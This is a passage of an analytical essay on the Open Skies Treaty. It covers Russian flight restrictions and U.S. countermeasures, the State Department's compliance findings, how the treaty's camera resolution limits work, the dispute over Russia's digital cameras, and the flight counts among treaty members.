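On 22 October 2018, the commission agreed on a distribution of flights for 2019, after Russia dropped its request to fly over Georgia. *Russia makes temporary concessions to Georgia in OSCE aerial surveillance programme* (2018), from the Georgian news outlet Agenda.ge, attributes the concession to international support for Georgia and adds that Russia was expected to ask again after 2019. Flights resumed in 2019, but neither country had changed its position on the border.

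An earlier dispute over status, which did not involve Russia, had also stalled the commission. Greece insisted on putting Cyprus's membership on the agenda, and Turkey, which does not recognize Cyprus, refused. Graef reports that this interrupted normal proceedings from January 2011 to July 2013.

### Crimea

After annexing Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, Russia designated a refueling airfield there and invited the other treaty members to fly over the peninsula. The other members, who considered Crimea part of Ukraine, declined. Lavikainen (2020) explains in *Turbulence in arms control* that Western officials could appear to recognize Russian rule by taking part in such a flight. He sees the offer as one of several Russian attempts to draw foreign representatives to Crimea.

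The other members could have flown over Crimea only under arrangements that treated it as Russian, and Ukraine could not offer a flight there because it did not control the peninsula. So from 2014, observers could not in practice use the treaty to photograph Crimea, where Russia was building up its forces. Russia had not closed the area, and the State Department did not include Crimea among the Open Skies violations in its 2019 and 2020 reports.

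### The flight over the 2019 exercise

The refusal in September 2019 came closest to the situation the treaty was meant to address, because the observers wanted to photograph a large military exercise in progress. Russia holds a major exercise in one of its military districts each year, and the 2019 exercise, Tsentr, was in the central district. An American and Canadian team arrived on 16 September with a plan that included several passes over the Orenburg region, where part of the exercise was taking place.

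According to the State Department's 2020 report, Russia gave the team a weather briefing and the usual notices to pilots about closed or dangerous airspace, none of which affected the route. Both sides signed the plan on 17 September with two minor changes. On 19 September, after the team had completed the first segment, Russian officials told it that air traffic controllers would not permit the second. Several hours later, the officials produced a notice apparently dated 16 September that restricted flights within a 150-kilometer ring around Orenburg airfield.

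The team first offered a route with less time over the exercise area. When Russia rejected that, the team proposed to fly at 37,000 feet (about 11,300 meters). The notice allowed aircraft above 27,000 feet, so an airliner could have flown the same path. Russia also rejected this proposal, and the team abandoned the mission. The State Department's formal finding dates the denial to 20 September.

Russia cited flight safety and offered to let the team stay beyond the normal 96 hours and fly the segment once the airspace was safe. The United States turned down the offer. Both governments agree on this much, but they disagree about whether a later flight was an adequate substitute. By then, the exercise the team had come to see would have been over in that area.

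The American case is strong. Russia proposed another time only after both sides had signed the plan, and the treaty does not let a host ask for changes after that point. The altitude offer makes the case stronger, because the route would then have complied with Russia's notice. Russia did not cite any of the grounds in Article VIII for prohibiting a flight. The two sides had not resolved the dispute when the United States left the treaty.

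### The American limits and Russia's reply to them

The United States announced its response in September 2017. A State Department official called the measures "reasonable and comparable" and said that Washington would reverse them if Russia returned to compliance (AIN's *US, Russia Trade Charges Over Open Skies Treaty Compliance* (2017)). There were three:

- The United States set a maximum distance of 900 kilometers for flights to the leeward Hawaiian islands. Hawaii is the home of its Pacific Fleet.
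- It stopped waiving certain rules of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American air traffic regulator, for observation flights.
- It stopped letting crews stay overnight at some refueling airfields on the mainland, where in its view they did not need to stop to reach the whole country.

Reif and Bugos date the American limits to 2016 and say they also covered the missile defense site at Fort Greely in Alaska. The date is probably wrong, because the State Department and press reports from the time point to September 2017, and in 2016 the United States was still widening Russia's access to its islands. It is less clear whether there was a limit in Alaska. Eurasia Daily Monitor also mentions one, citing the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, but the State Department lists no distance limit there. The stricter aviation rules or the loss of overnight stays may have restricted Alaskan flights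 in practice.

The Hawaiian limit resembles the one over Kaliningrad but has a better legal basis. Hawaii is far more than 600 kilometers from the American mainland, so the United States could set special procedures for it under Annex E. The other two measures withdrew favors that the treaty did not require. The United States could therefore put pressure on Russia by reducing its access while claiming to comply with the treaty.

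Russia announced its own countermeasures in October 2017. It stopped following bilateral arrangements from 2006, 2007, 2008 and 2011 that had made flights easier, and said it would apply its published air traffic rules strictly. It also ended overnight stays at three refueling airfields for flights involving the United States. According to RFE/RL's *Russia To Limit U.S. Military Surveillance Flights Over Russia Next Year* (2017), the new limits would start on 1 January 2018.

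The American measures did not achieve their main aim. Russia kept the sublimit over Kaliningrad through 2019, and both countries' countermeasures remained in effect that year. Russia's April 2018 offer on the Georgian border followed both the American measures and a January meeting at which the United States and several allies discussed how to bring Russia back into compliance. The timing does not show which of these, if either, prompted the offer.

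### Comparing Kaliningrad with Alaska

The Russian Foreign Ministry argued that the American limits were harsher. It said Western countries could still photograph 77 to 98 percent of Kaliningrad on one flight, while Russia could photograph only 2.7 percent of Alaska. However, Alaska is about 114 times as large, covering about 1.72 million square kilometers, including water, compared with about 15,100 for Kaliningrad, including its coastal lagoons.

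The area a flight photographs is roughly the length of its track multiplied by the width of the strip its cameras cover. Over Kaliningrad, a 500-kilometer track needs a strip about 23 kilometers wide to capture 77 percent of the region, and about 30 kilometers wide to capture 98 percent. The 23-kilometer width fits Graef's description of American panoramic cameras. The 98 percent figure is optimistic because it assumes that neighboring strips never overlap and that no photograph extends beyond the region.

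Applying the same strip widths to Alaska gives the length of track behind the figure of 2.7 percent.

| | Kaliningrad | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Area (square kilometers) | 15,100 | 1,720,000 |
| Share photographed, according to Russia | 77–98% | 2.7% |
| Ground photographed (square kilometers) | 11,600–14,800 | 46,400 |
| Width of strip (kilometers) | 23–30, worked out from the share | 23–30, assumed to be the same |
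| Length of track (kilometers) | 500, the sublimit | 1,600–2,000, worked out from the share |

By Russia's own figures, a flight over Alaska photographs three to four times as much ground as a flight over Kaliningrad. A 500-kilometer flight over Alaska would capture less than 1 percent of the state. To photograph 77 percent of it with the same cameras, an aircraft would have to fly about 57,000 kilometers, nearly one and a half times around the Earth. Alaska's larger size accounts for the whole gap between the two percentages, and the gap would have been wider if the flights had been equally long. Counting only land in both places barely changes the results.

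The 2.7 percent figure also does not show that the United States had restricted flights over Alaska. In 1992, the maximum flight distance from Elmendorf, the Alaskan airfield, was 3,000 kilometers. If the Russian cameras photographed a strip 23 to 30 kilometers wide, a flight of that length would cover 4 to 5 percent of the state, so an American restriction could have reduced coverage by a third to a half. But a full-length flight would also cover only 2.7 percent if the strip was about 15 kilometers wide.

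The narrower strip would also explain the American claim about Kaliningrad. With a strip 15 kilometers wide, covering the whole region takes about 1,000 kilometers of flight, twice the sublimit. Russia may therefore have assumed wide strips when estimating Western coverage and narrow ones when estimating its own, though the two governments could also have allowed differently for turns and overlap.

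Hawaii is a closer comparison. Its land area is about 16,600 square kilometers, slightly more than Kaliningrad's, and the American limit was 900 kilometers, compared with Russia's 500. But the main islands stretch across about 600 kilometers of ocean, so an aircraft would spend much of its flight over water. Given this geography, neither limit is clearly more generous. The stronger argument against Russia is that the treaty did not allow a sublimit on flights from Kubinka, regardless of how much of the region they could still observe.

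### What the State Department found

For years, the State Department avoided accusing Russia outright of violating the treaty. Graef found that the department's public reports from 2005 to 2017 described "serious compliance concerns" or a failure to meet obligations. On 20 June 2017, the United States told the commission in Vienna that it had formally determined Russia to be in violation, and the department first published this finding in its 2018 report. Russia's conduct had changed less than the American wording. The Georgian strip dated from 2010 and the Kaliningrad sublimit from 2014, although Russia did reject three American flight plans over Kaliningrad in 2017.

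Canfil (2020), in *The U.S. Will Exit the Open Skies Treaty and It's Unclear Why*, writes of the 2018 report that almost all the American allegations concerned restrictions on Russian airspace, and that the State Department marked the issue "resolved" because Russia had accepted the objections and not repeated its mistakes since 2014. But the airspace disputes cannot all have been resolved, because the 2018 report found Russia in violation over Kaliningrad, according to Arms Control Today, and over the Georgian border strip, according to the State Department's later reports.

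The most likely candidate is the dispute over traveling officials. Russia diverted an American flight over that dispute in 2014, the year Canfil gives, and promised in June 2017 to stop. The altitude limits over Chechnya fit less well, because Russia kept them until 2016. In September 2018, Andrea Thompson, the undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Senate that Russia had recently resolved one violation and made overtures on another, but refused to address Kaliningrad. She did not name the resolved violation, but her account fits the dispute over traveling officials. The overtures were presumably the April offer on the Georgian border.

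| Dispute | 2018 report | 2019 report | 2020 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaliningrad sublimit | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Strip along the Georgian border | Violation | Violation, open to review if Russia lifted the limit | Violation, after the refusal in April 2019 |
| Closures for traveling officials | Probably the item marked resolved | No finding | No finding |
| Flight over the Tsentr exercise | Had not happened | Had not happened | New violation |

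Each report mainly covers the year before its date, so the State Department did not include the September 2019 refusal until 2020. The 2019 report had little new evidence because no regular flights took place in 2018 to test the restrictions. Both reports describe Georgia's refusal of Russian flights only in a short note, as a response to Russia's conduct, and do not assess whether Georgia was complying. In 2019, the Russian Foreign Ministry published a reply to the American findings, with a section on problems with American observance of the treaty.

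The State Department never claimed that Russia had committed a "material breach" of the Open Skies Treaty, a claim it had made about the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In treaty law, a material breach is a violation serious enough to justify another party in ending or suspending the agreement. In March 2021, while the Biden administration was considering whether to rejoin Open Skies, the State Department told allies that Russia was still violating the treaty, but acknowledged that these violations were not of the same magnitude as those of the missile treaty (Arms Control Today's *Russia Puts Open Skies Withdrawal Process Into Motion*).

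## Digital cameras and the claim that Russia gained more

From 2015, American officers warned Congress that Russia's switch from film to digital cameras on its observation flights would give it much better intelligence on American bases, ports and infrastructure. The new cameras had to meet the same 30-centimeter resolution limit as the old ones, so the strength of the officers' complaint depends on what that limit does and does not restrict.

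### From bars on the ground to a minimum altitude

The detail in an aerial photograph depends on the camera's altitude, the focal length of its lens, and how fine a pattern its film or sensor can record. Focal length is roughly the distance between the lens and the film, and a longer one gives a larger image. Dividing altitude by focal length gives the scale. From 3,000 meters, a 100-millimeter lens shrinks everything 30,000 times, so an object 30 centimeters wide makes a mark a hundredth of a millimeter wide. If the film is too coarse to record a mark that small, the object won't show up in the photograph. At half the altitude, the mark is twice as wide.

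In a digital camera, the scale also determines how much ground each pixel covers. If the pixels in this example are 0.007 millimeters wide, each covers 21 centimeters of ground. Dunay and colleagues calculate that a camera needs pixels that each cover about that much ground to separate bars 30 centimeters wide reliably. If each pixel covers 30 centimeters, the camera will probably separate the bars, but this depends on how they line up with the pixels.

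Inspectors under the treaty measure resolution by photographing a calibration target. Germany's target had 19 pairs of black bars, from 50 to 6.25 centimeters wide, each pair about 11 percent narrower than the one before. Ten inspectors from different countries examine the negative through a magnifier, and each picks the narrowest pair they can still see as two bars. The inspectors discard the highest and lowest answers and average the other eight.

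A formula that the Open Skies Consultative Commission adopted turns this measurement into a minimum altitude:

minimum altitude = H × (30 ÷ L) × (0.4 ÷ K)^0.45

H is the altitude of the test pass, L is the measured resolution in centimeters, and K is the contrast between the white and black parts of the target in the photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the white is C times as bright as the black, K is (C − 1) ÷ (C + 1). Strong contrast makes bars easier to tell apart, so a camera looks sharper over a high-contrast target. The members therefore agreed on a reference contrast of 0.4, with white about 2.3 times as bright as black, and the last term corrects for any difference from it. The inspectors use at least five photographs and average the results.

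A German observation aircraft once photographed its target from 900 meters, and the narrowest bars that analysts could separate were 17.7 centimeters wide. At the reference contrast, the minimum altitude would be 900 × 30 ÷ 17.7, or about 1,525 meters. If the white had been four times as bright as the black, K would be 0.6, the last term would be 0.83, and the minimum altitude would drop to about 1,270 meters. (The contrast figures are assumptions, and the photograph came from a video camera, for which the commission had a separate decision, so this only illustrates the method.)

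The method is less exact than the formula suggests. At a trial in 2001, a German and a French target gave minimum altitudes 20 percent apart because their bars had different spacing. The members agreed to tolerate resolutions between 25 and 35 centimeters. Dunay and colleagues showed that software could measure more precisely. Fitting a model of the target to the German photograph gave a pixel size of 17.3 centimeters, to within a millimeter. They still recommended keeping the human inspectors, because the simplicity of judging by eye might have made the procedure credible to both sides.

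The treaty's definition of resolution is also more lenient than its wording suggests. Photographic specialists usually measure resolution as the width of one black bar plus one white gap, but the treaty counts only the bar. So 30 centimeters under the treaty is 60 centimeters in the usual measure. Many participants were disappointed to learn that the images would be less sharp than they had expected.

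The treaty limits image resolution but not the area photographed, so better equipment can cover more ground on one flight. The 2002 certifications show how much equipment mattered even with film.

| Camera | Focal length | Film | Minimum altitude | Width of strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian AFA-41 | 75 mm | Type 42L | 1,210 m | 2.8 km |
| Russian AFA-41 | 100 mm | Type 42L | 1,711 m | 3.1 km |
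| Russian AFA-41 | 100 mm | Type 38 | 3,103 m | 5.6 km |
| American KA-91 (panoramic) | 427 mm | Kodak Tri-X | 4,834 m | 10.2 km |
| American KA-91 (panoramic) | 427 mm | Kodak 3412 | 10,814 m | 22.8 km |

With the same 100-millimeter lens, a finer film raised both the Russian camera's minimum altitude and the width of its strip by about 80 percent. Dunay and colleagues point out that the negotiators could have limited the width of the strip instead of the resolution, which would have equalized the territory each side photographed. They infer that the negotiators cared more about examining particular places than about searching large areas. This choice favored the United States at the time, because its panoramic camera photographed a strip about four times as wide as Russia's best camera did.

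### What changed when Russia replaced film

The members had expected the move to digital cameras. According to Brookings' *The case for Open Skies* (2016), digital sensors first appeared in the commission's documents in 2007, and members agreed at a 2010 review conference that they would need to switch soon. At the next review conference, in June 2015, Rose Gottemoeller, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, said that the members had made "a good start" on a transition that Russia had initiated.

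In February 2016, Russia submitted technical data on a digital camera for its long-range Tu-154 aircraft, which began a 120-day certification period (SC Magazine's *Russia seeks to use ‘high-powered digital cameras’ on planes flying over U.S*). That June, 64 experts from 22 treaty members tested the cameras at Kubinka and Maikop, according to Ruaviation, a Russian aviation news site. They flew with the Tu-154's cameras for two days and checked the operating altitude of a near-infrared sensor on the smaller An-30B. The Russian Defense Ministry announced that the equipment fully met treaty requirements. It also expected Russia to be a few years ahead of the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Italy in adopting digital cameras (Sputnik's *Russia First to Adopt Digital Cameras on Open Skies Flights* (2016)).

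State Department and Joint Chiefs of Staff officials agreed that the cameras were within the treaty's limits. Brookings reports that these officials saw no additional capabilities, only a change from film to digital. That was true of resolution, but the treaty's original film was black and white, while the new sensor recorded red, green, blue and near-infrared. Near-infrared is reflected sunlight just beyond what the eye can see, unlike the heat that the treaty's infrared scanners record. Living leaves reflect near-infrared strongly and many paints and fabrics do not, so it can help an analyst tell vegetation from camouflage at the same resolution.

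The number of images also grew. Film is bulky and sensitive, and according to the camera manufacturer Teledyne Imaging, the equipment it required on the American aircraft included seven refrigerated coolers. A digital camera needs only data storage. An aircraft that flew 5,000 kilometers and photographed a strip five kilometers wide would cover 25,000 square kilometers. With 30-centimeter pixels and four bands, that is about 1.1 trillion pixel values. At two bytes each, they would take up a little over two terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary disk.

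Digital cameras also let analysts work faster. Film needs developing and scanning after landing before a computer can process it. Digital images are ready when the aircraft lands, and software can compare them with earlier images or search them for particular objects. The treaty still banned transmitting images during the flight, so the time saved was in the hours and days after landing.

General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, raised the more serious possibility that Russia might keep the raw data and later "refine resolution beyond that allowed in the treaty". He did so in a written answer to Congress after a March 2016 hearing, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If Russia did this, the 30-centimeter limit would no longer hold.

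Dunay and colleagues found in 2004 that software can sharpen an image only if the blur spreads over more than one pixel, analysts know the blur's shape, the blur is uniform across the image, and the image contains little random noise. Even then, processing cannot recover detail finer than the pixels allow. In the German photograph from 900 meters, the blur was no wider than a pixel, so processing could have improved the contrast but not revealed new detail. Inspectors can check all this with the calibration target.

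Their analysis does not fully rule out Rand's concern. An aircraft may fly below its camera's natural minimum altitude if a filter or software degrades the image to a resolution of 30 centimeters. Software can sometimes reverse a uniform blur, so Dunay and colleagues advised also reducing the number of pixels when degrading an image digitally. If Russia degraded its images only after recording them, and kept the originals, it would have sharper pictures than it shared. Combining several overlapping frames can also recover somewhat finer detail than one frame contains. Certification covers how a state processes and copies its digital images, so American inspectors had a chance to look for such a loophole. Rand wrote that Russia "could potentially" do this but did not claim that it had.

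Digital images can still show details smaller than the 30-centimeter limit, as film could. Dunay and colleagues print an aerial image of a sports field with pixels about 70 centimeters wide, in which white lines about 10 centimeters wide are partly visible against the grass.

### What American officers told Congress

On 3 February 2015, a year before Russia applied to use the Tu-154's digital camera, Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Armed Services Committee that "the Open Skies construct was designed for a different era" and that he was "very concerned about how it is applied today". He asked to explain in a closed hearing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia’s Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA “Concern”* (2015) noted that other senior defense officials did not seem to share his view. Admiral Cecil Haney, head of Strategic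 Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told Congress that his command's capabilities were "not significantly impacted" by the flights, any more than they had been since 2002.

At a hearing on 26 February 2015, Representative Mike Rogers asked whether the head of US European Command had objected in 2014 to approving Russian requests under the treaty. Brian McKeon, a Pentagon official, did not answer directly but said the government had found ways to reduce the "specific concerns". A classified letter contained both the concerns and the remedies.

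Haney sounded more worried a year later. On 24 February 2016, days after Russia's application, he told a House subcommittee that he was concerned about any ability of another nation to learn about American critical infrastructure. Brookings quotes that part of his answer, but Inside Defense also reports that he was not surprised that Russia wanted more advanced equipment, and that he had "respect for said treaty" because it allowed for transparency and information sharing.

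Haney went further in a statement that The New American, a conservative magazine, describes as written. He called the treaty "a critical component of Russia's intelligence collection capability directed at the United States". He also said that the vulnerabilities exposed by the data, and the costs of reducing them, were "increasingly difficult to characterize", an admission that he could not easily say how large the harm was.

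Stewart gave the fullest public explanation on 2 March 2016, again before the House Armed Services Committee. He said that what an observer can see, "the amount of data you can collect" and "the things you can do with post-processing" together let Russia get "incredible foundational intelligence on critical infrastructure, bases, ports, all of our facilities". Foundational intelligence is the basic reference information about a country's installations that military planners use. In his opinion, "it gives them a significant advantage".

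Stewart spoke of quantity and processing, which did improve with digital cameras, and he did not claim that the cameras broke the resolution limit. His conclusion is harder to test because neither officer publicly described a particular Russian image, a weakness that a flight had exposed, or an attack plan that drew on the flights. They also did not compare the flights with what Russia already got from satellites, spies and public sources, and the size of the advantage depends on that comparison. Classified evidence may have supported them, but outsiders could not assess it.

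Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the Navy's submarine missile programs, received the same written question as Rand, on whether the sensors were a significant concern for nuclear forces, and answered no. He wrote that the images were similar to what commercial satellites offered and had "only incremental value" beside Russia's other means of gathering intelligence. Part of the disagreement may come from the weapons each man was responsible for. Benedict's missiles spend much of their time at sea on submarines, out of sight of aircraft, while Rand's weapons were in fixed silos and on bomber bases.

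The complaint broadened in 2020, when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo claimed that Russia was using the images to help plan precision strikes on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. According to Open Nuclear Network's *An Open Question* (2020), American officials declined to give examples and acknowledged that observing such infrastructure did not violate the treaty. An official history on the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's site lists industrial sites and the White House among the places that observers may fly over, so the 2017 flight over Washington and Bedminster, New Jersey, was also lawful.

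### The American delay and the Tu-214ON

The United States could have had digital cameras too. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst writing for the Stimson Center in March 2016, traced the delay to the Pentagon. A 2012 policy directive told the Pentagon to go ahead with the upgrade, but it did not ask companies for proposals until 2015 and had still not chosen a contractor when Krepon wrote. He put the cost at "perhaps $45 million" and concluded that the delay came from the upgrade's low priority rather than a lack of money.

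The Air Force described its film cameras as "nearly obsolete, frequently unreliable, hard and increasingly expensive to maintain". Its February 2015 budget documents scheduled the digital system to be fully ready in late 2019, more than three years after Russia's. Part of the advantage Stewart described was therefore a gap in equipment that the United States had the right, the technology and the money to close.

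The next dispute was over the Tu-214ON, a newer Russian aircraft with digital cameras. In September 2018, experts from the treaty's members inspected it outside Moscow for ten days. The Russian military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda reported that 22 members certified the aircraft, but that the head of the American delegation refused to sign the final document and gave no reason (The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says*). Open Nuclear Network confirms the refusal and adds that the United States later reversed it.

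Certification gave Washington considerable leverage, since a single participating state could hold up an aircraft. But inspectors certify only that sensors meet the agreed limits, and the rules do not let a state reject a compliant camera on the grounds that the other side would learn too much. The United States could delay the Tu-214ON, but to keep it out permanently, it would have had to show a breach of the limits or openly block a compliant aircraft. The reversal suggests that it had no technical case, although it might also have made a political decision to resume flights.

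### Equal rights and unequal gains

Krepon asked why commercially available sensors, operating within agreed limits, should put the United States at a disadvantage. He proposed equipping the American aircraft with similar ones. The treaty's rule that sensors must be commercially available to all members supports him. According to a press release from the camera's maker, the Russian developer VEGA announced that it had chosen the DMC II 140, a camera on general sale (AECCafe's *Z/I Imaging DMC II*). The Russian Defense Ministry later called its system domestically produced, however, so it is uncertain whether this was the camera that flew in 2016. Canfil argues on legal grounds that technology lawful for one member is lawful for all.

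New American cameras would have ended the difference in equipment, but Russia might still have gained more from the treaty. American satellites already took sharper pictures of Russia than any treaty aircraft could, so better cameras would have added little to what Washington knew. Drawing on papers from the Duma's debate on ratifying the treaty, Dunay and colleagues report that Russia found images with a resolution between 30 and 60 centimeters particularly valuable because its own satellites were less sharp. They add that the United States, with better reconnaissance technology, would judge this differently. This is the best public evidence for the American claim that Russia gained more, and it comes from the Russian side. But it dates from 2001, and Russia may have depended less on the flights by 2016.

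Brookings argues that the flights still favored the United States because Russia is the more closed society, and Krepon traces this reasoning to Eisenhower's 1955 proposal. But an open society reveals more about its policy and spending than about the layout of its naval bases, and the United States already knew the layout of Russian naval bases from satellites.

Canfil also argues that because members share the data, any advantage Russia gained from better cameras would go to everyone else as well. This works for smaller countries, which could get better images of Russia's neighbors or of each other, but not for the United States. When Russia photographs an American port and sends Washington a copy, Americans learn what Russia has seen, which helps them decide what to cover or move, but they learn nothing about Russia.

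Sharing was not always equal in practice either. The State Department complained in its 2015 compliance report that Russia still did not provide first-generation duplicate negatives of film from its flights over the United States. Each generation of copying loses some detail, so the American copies may have been less detailed than the Russian originals. Digital files can be copied without loss, so the switch to digital cameras should have removed this problem, provided that Russia shared everything it recorded.

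Canfil also sees a contradiction in the American case. Officials claimed that digital sensors gave Russia an unfair advantage, but also that the treaty was useless because Google Earth offered sharper images. The two claims are compatible if the treaty was useful only to Russia, but Russians can use Google Earth too. If its images were sharper, Russia would have had little reason to want the flights for their detail, so officials could not rely on that comparison and also claim that Russia gained a lot.

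Krepon made a similar comparison in 2016, when he wrote that anyone could buy satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimeters. American licenses allowed companies to sell images that sharp, but the sharpest commercial satellite in orbit, WorldView-3, had pixels of about 31 centimeters. Satellite companies quote the size of a pixel and the treaty uses the width of a bar, but the two figures are close in practice. In the German calibration photograph, the pixels were 17.3 centimeters wide and the narrowest visible bars were 17.7. The best commercial images in 2016 were therefore about as detailed as the treaty allowed.

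Aircraft still had some advantages over satellites, which follow predictable orbits and can have their view blocked by clouds. Aircraft could sometimes fly below the clouds, but a crew whose camera was not allowed to operate below 3,100 meters could not use it under clouds at 1,500 meters. Some members fitted filters that degraded the image so that they could fly lower. Observation flights also routinely produce overlapping pairs of images, which analysts can use to measure the height of objects. And Russia could photograph a long strip of the United States in one flight, without having to buy the images from an American satellite company.

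These advantages matter most for things that move or change, such as aircraft on a runway or troops on exercise. Stewart and Haney were worried mainly about ports, bases and infrastructure, which stay in place for decades. A buyer who wants a picture of a port can wait for a satellite to pass on a clear day, so the comparison with commercial imagery is the strongest reply to the warning the officers stressed most. The flights could still give Russia a large, uniform set of images of many sites, with four bands and height measurements, at little cost. That would be useful to a military planner, but it is hard to reconcile with Haney's phrase "a critical component" unless the classified evidence showed something more.

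In response to critics who judged the treaty by the intelligence it produced, the State Department argued that the treaty's main value lay in "building transparency and confidence, not intelligence gathering" (Council on Foreign Relations' *Taking Stock of the Treaty on Open Skies*). On that view, Russia could learn more from the flights than the United States did without the United States being worse off, as long as the flights made both sides less afraid of attack. Stewart and Haney, however, were responsible for protecting particular installations, whatever the flights did for confidence.

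## Who flew over whom, and the flights over Ukraine

Both governments report that the United States flew over Russia more often than Russia flew over the United States. The American officers who said that Russia gained more could still be right, because they were judging the value of the images rather than the number of flights. But the flight record shows how much each country wanted the flights and how much other members depended on them.

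### How many flights, and over whom

Members had made 1,000 observation flights by September 2013 (U.S. State Department, *1,000 Observation Flights Under the Treaty on Open Skies*, 2013) and 1,500 by early October 2019 (Congressional Research Service). Almost a third went over Russia and Belarus (Carnegie Endowment, *Is There a Future for Open Skies Without Russia?*, 2021).

The State Department used to post a full list of flights on its website. Alexandra Bell of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and her co-author Anthony Wier cite a table of the 2017 flights posted there, dated May 2018. *What the United States loses by quitting the Open Skies treaty*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article reposted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, therefore dates the end of the practice slightly too early, to the start of Donald Trump's presidency.

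In 2020, IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, published Graef and Moritz Kütt's own record of the flights from 2002 to 2019. They hoped it would weaken the case for American withdrawal. Their data came from a NATO source, so the record is not fully independent of governments. Both their record and the official figures show more American flights over Russia than Russian flights over the United States, but the published counts differ on the size of the gap.

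| Count | American flights over Russia | Russian flights over the United States |
|---|---|---|
| State Department, 2002 to mid-July 2017 | 104 | 66 |
| German institute SWP, from 2002 | About 200 | About 70 (to 2016) |
| Russian Foreign Ministry, 2020 | About twice the Russian number | Five to six a year |
| SWP, 2019 only | 18 | 7 |

The first row comes from Code and Dagger's *Russians Over Wichita*, which also gives the State Department's total of 1,377 for all members at that date. The SWP figures come from *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), and the Russian figures come from the Foreign Ministry's question-and-answer paper, *Treaty on Open Skies*.

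Later flights cannot explain the gap between 104 and about 200, since there were no regular flights in 2018 and the United States made only 18 over Russia in 2019. The larger number probably also includes allied-led flights that American officers joined, since SWP writes of American participation. The Turkish broadcaster TRT World reports 201 American missions over Russia and Belarus.

The State Department's claim that the United States flew nearly three times as often as Russia is consistent with 200 American flights and 70 Russian ones. Russia's claim of a two-to-one ratio also fits about 200 American flights, but it assumes more Russian ones. The ministry's average of five to six Russian flights a year would make 85 to 102 over the 17 years with regular flights, while the State Department's count averages little more than four a year. The ministry gave no list of flights to support its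 average.

Russia spread its flights much more widely than the United States, whose flights were almost all over Russia. According to the Carnegie Endowment, only 12 percent of Russia's flights were over the United States. Since there were about 70 of these, Russia would have flown nearly 600 in all, slightly more than the roughly 500 that Russia and Belarus accepted.

The Russian Foreign Ministry, by contrast, complained that because NATO members did not fly over each other, Russia had no one from whom to get images of NATO territory, while NATO members could pool their images of Russia. Russia could still photograph NATO countries itself, and did so hundreds of times. The complaint is stronger when applied to the United States alone. The United States could get images from about 500 flights over Russia and Belarus, including those made by other countries, while Russia could get images of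 the United States only from its own 70 or so flights there.

### Why a count of flights does not measure intelligence

The flight count doesn't measure how much ground each flight photographed. With the best film certified in 2002, the American panoramic camera could cover a strip 22.8 kilometers wide, and the Russian camera a strip of 5.6 kilometers. If every flight had used its maximum distance (5,000 kilometers from Kubinka, 4,900 from Washington), the 104 American flights would have photographed about 11.9 million square kilometers and the 66 Russian flights 1.8 million. That is a ratio of more than six to one, compared with 1.6 to one in flights. Clouds, shorter routes and repeat visits reduced the actual coverage, and Russia's digital cameras may have narrowed the gap after 2016.

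But area doesn't measure intelligence value either. An analyst may learn more from a picture of a new pier at a naval base than from a thousand kilometers of forest, and how much they learn also depends on what they already knew. Because Russia's satellites were worse, 66 flights could have been worth more to Russia than 104 were to the United States, which is consistent with what the American officers claimed.

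Bell and Wier, citing a 2016 State Department fact sheet, write that treaty aircraft had become the best tool available for photographing significant parts of Russia. This is hard to reconcile with the sharper images from American satellites, unless the aircraft photographed places that clouds often hid from the satellites or that the satellites rarely had time to cover.

How often each country chose to fly is better evidence of how much it valued the flights. Each could make up to 21 a year over the other. Russia made about four to seven, which is surprisingly few for what Admiral Haney called "a critical component" of its intelligence collection. The officers could answer that planners do not need to photograph a port every month.

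The United States also used less than half of its overall quota of 42 flights, partly because its two aircraft dated from the 1960s. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis told a senator that in 2017 the United States had been unable to complete about a third of its scheduled missions over Russia. For 2020, it planned to fly the full 21 flights over Russia, while Russia kept its seven.

### Shared flights

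The treaty lets several members observe together from one aircraft. Nuclear Watch New Mexico reports that the United States made 112 flights on its own OC-135B aircraft between 2002 and 2019, about half of them with Canada or European states. The State Department's counts of 104 flights by mid-2017 and 18 in 2019 already total 122, so either the counts treat shared flights differently or some American missions used other countries' planes. According to the Stimson Center, American partners over Russia in 2015 included Ukraine, Canada, France, Germany, the Czech Republic, Britain, Turkey, Italy and Romania.

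Sharing equipment saved money and let countries without an observation aircraft take part. Nine states, known as the Pod Group, used a common set of cameras. Germany lost its only observation aircraft in a crash in 1997 and relied on other members' planes for two decades before it bought a new one.

*Czech and American soldiers monitor the Russia-Ukraine border* (Casey and Holecek, 2014) describes a mission from 21 to 25 April 2014 in which four Czech experts flew with an American team, with six Russians on board. They made two six-hour flights from Kubinka along Russia's border with Ukraine, covering about 5,000 kilometers in total. The team had changed its route because of the crisis, with Russia's agreement. Because of the resolution limit, the aircraft could not take photographs from below three kilometers. The Americans kept the original film and gave copies to the Russians and the Czechs.

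The Czech team leader said the team had photographed military bases and storage areas, but also nuclear power plants and dams. Pompeo later accused Russia of photographing this kind of critical infrastructure for its own targeting. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that American aircraft filmed more than "parks and beaches", and the Czech account supports Russia on this point. Both sides used the treaty to photograph civilian sites that would matter in a war.

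### Why European members valued images they could show

European members without reconnaissance satellites saw American satellite images only when the United States chose to share them. George Shultz, a former secretary of state, called the flights "their only means of alleviating security concerns through timely overhead imagery". This overstates the case. By the mid-2010s, commercial satellite images were about as sharp as those from the flights, though buyers could not choose the time and route as observing teams could.

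The allies could also show treaty images to others without revealing what American satellites could do. Good Authority's *The U.S. plans to withdraw from the Open Skies treaty* (2020) describes the images as a common pool of verified information for allies and adversaries. SWP adds that governments make political choices about which intelligence to share, whereas treaty members collect images jointly while officials from the observed state watch. This made it hard for Russia to claim the images were fake, though it could still dispute what they meant.

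Bell and Wier argue that after the faulty American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, many smaller allies would not want to depend on Washington for pictures of Russia. These countries valued independence even if American satellite images were sharper. Germany's and Romania's investments in new sensors support this.

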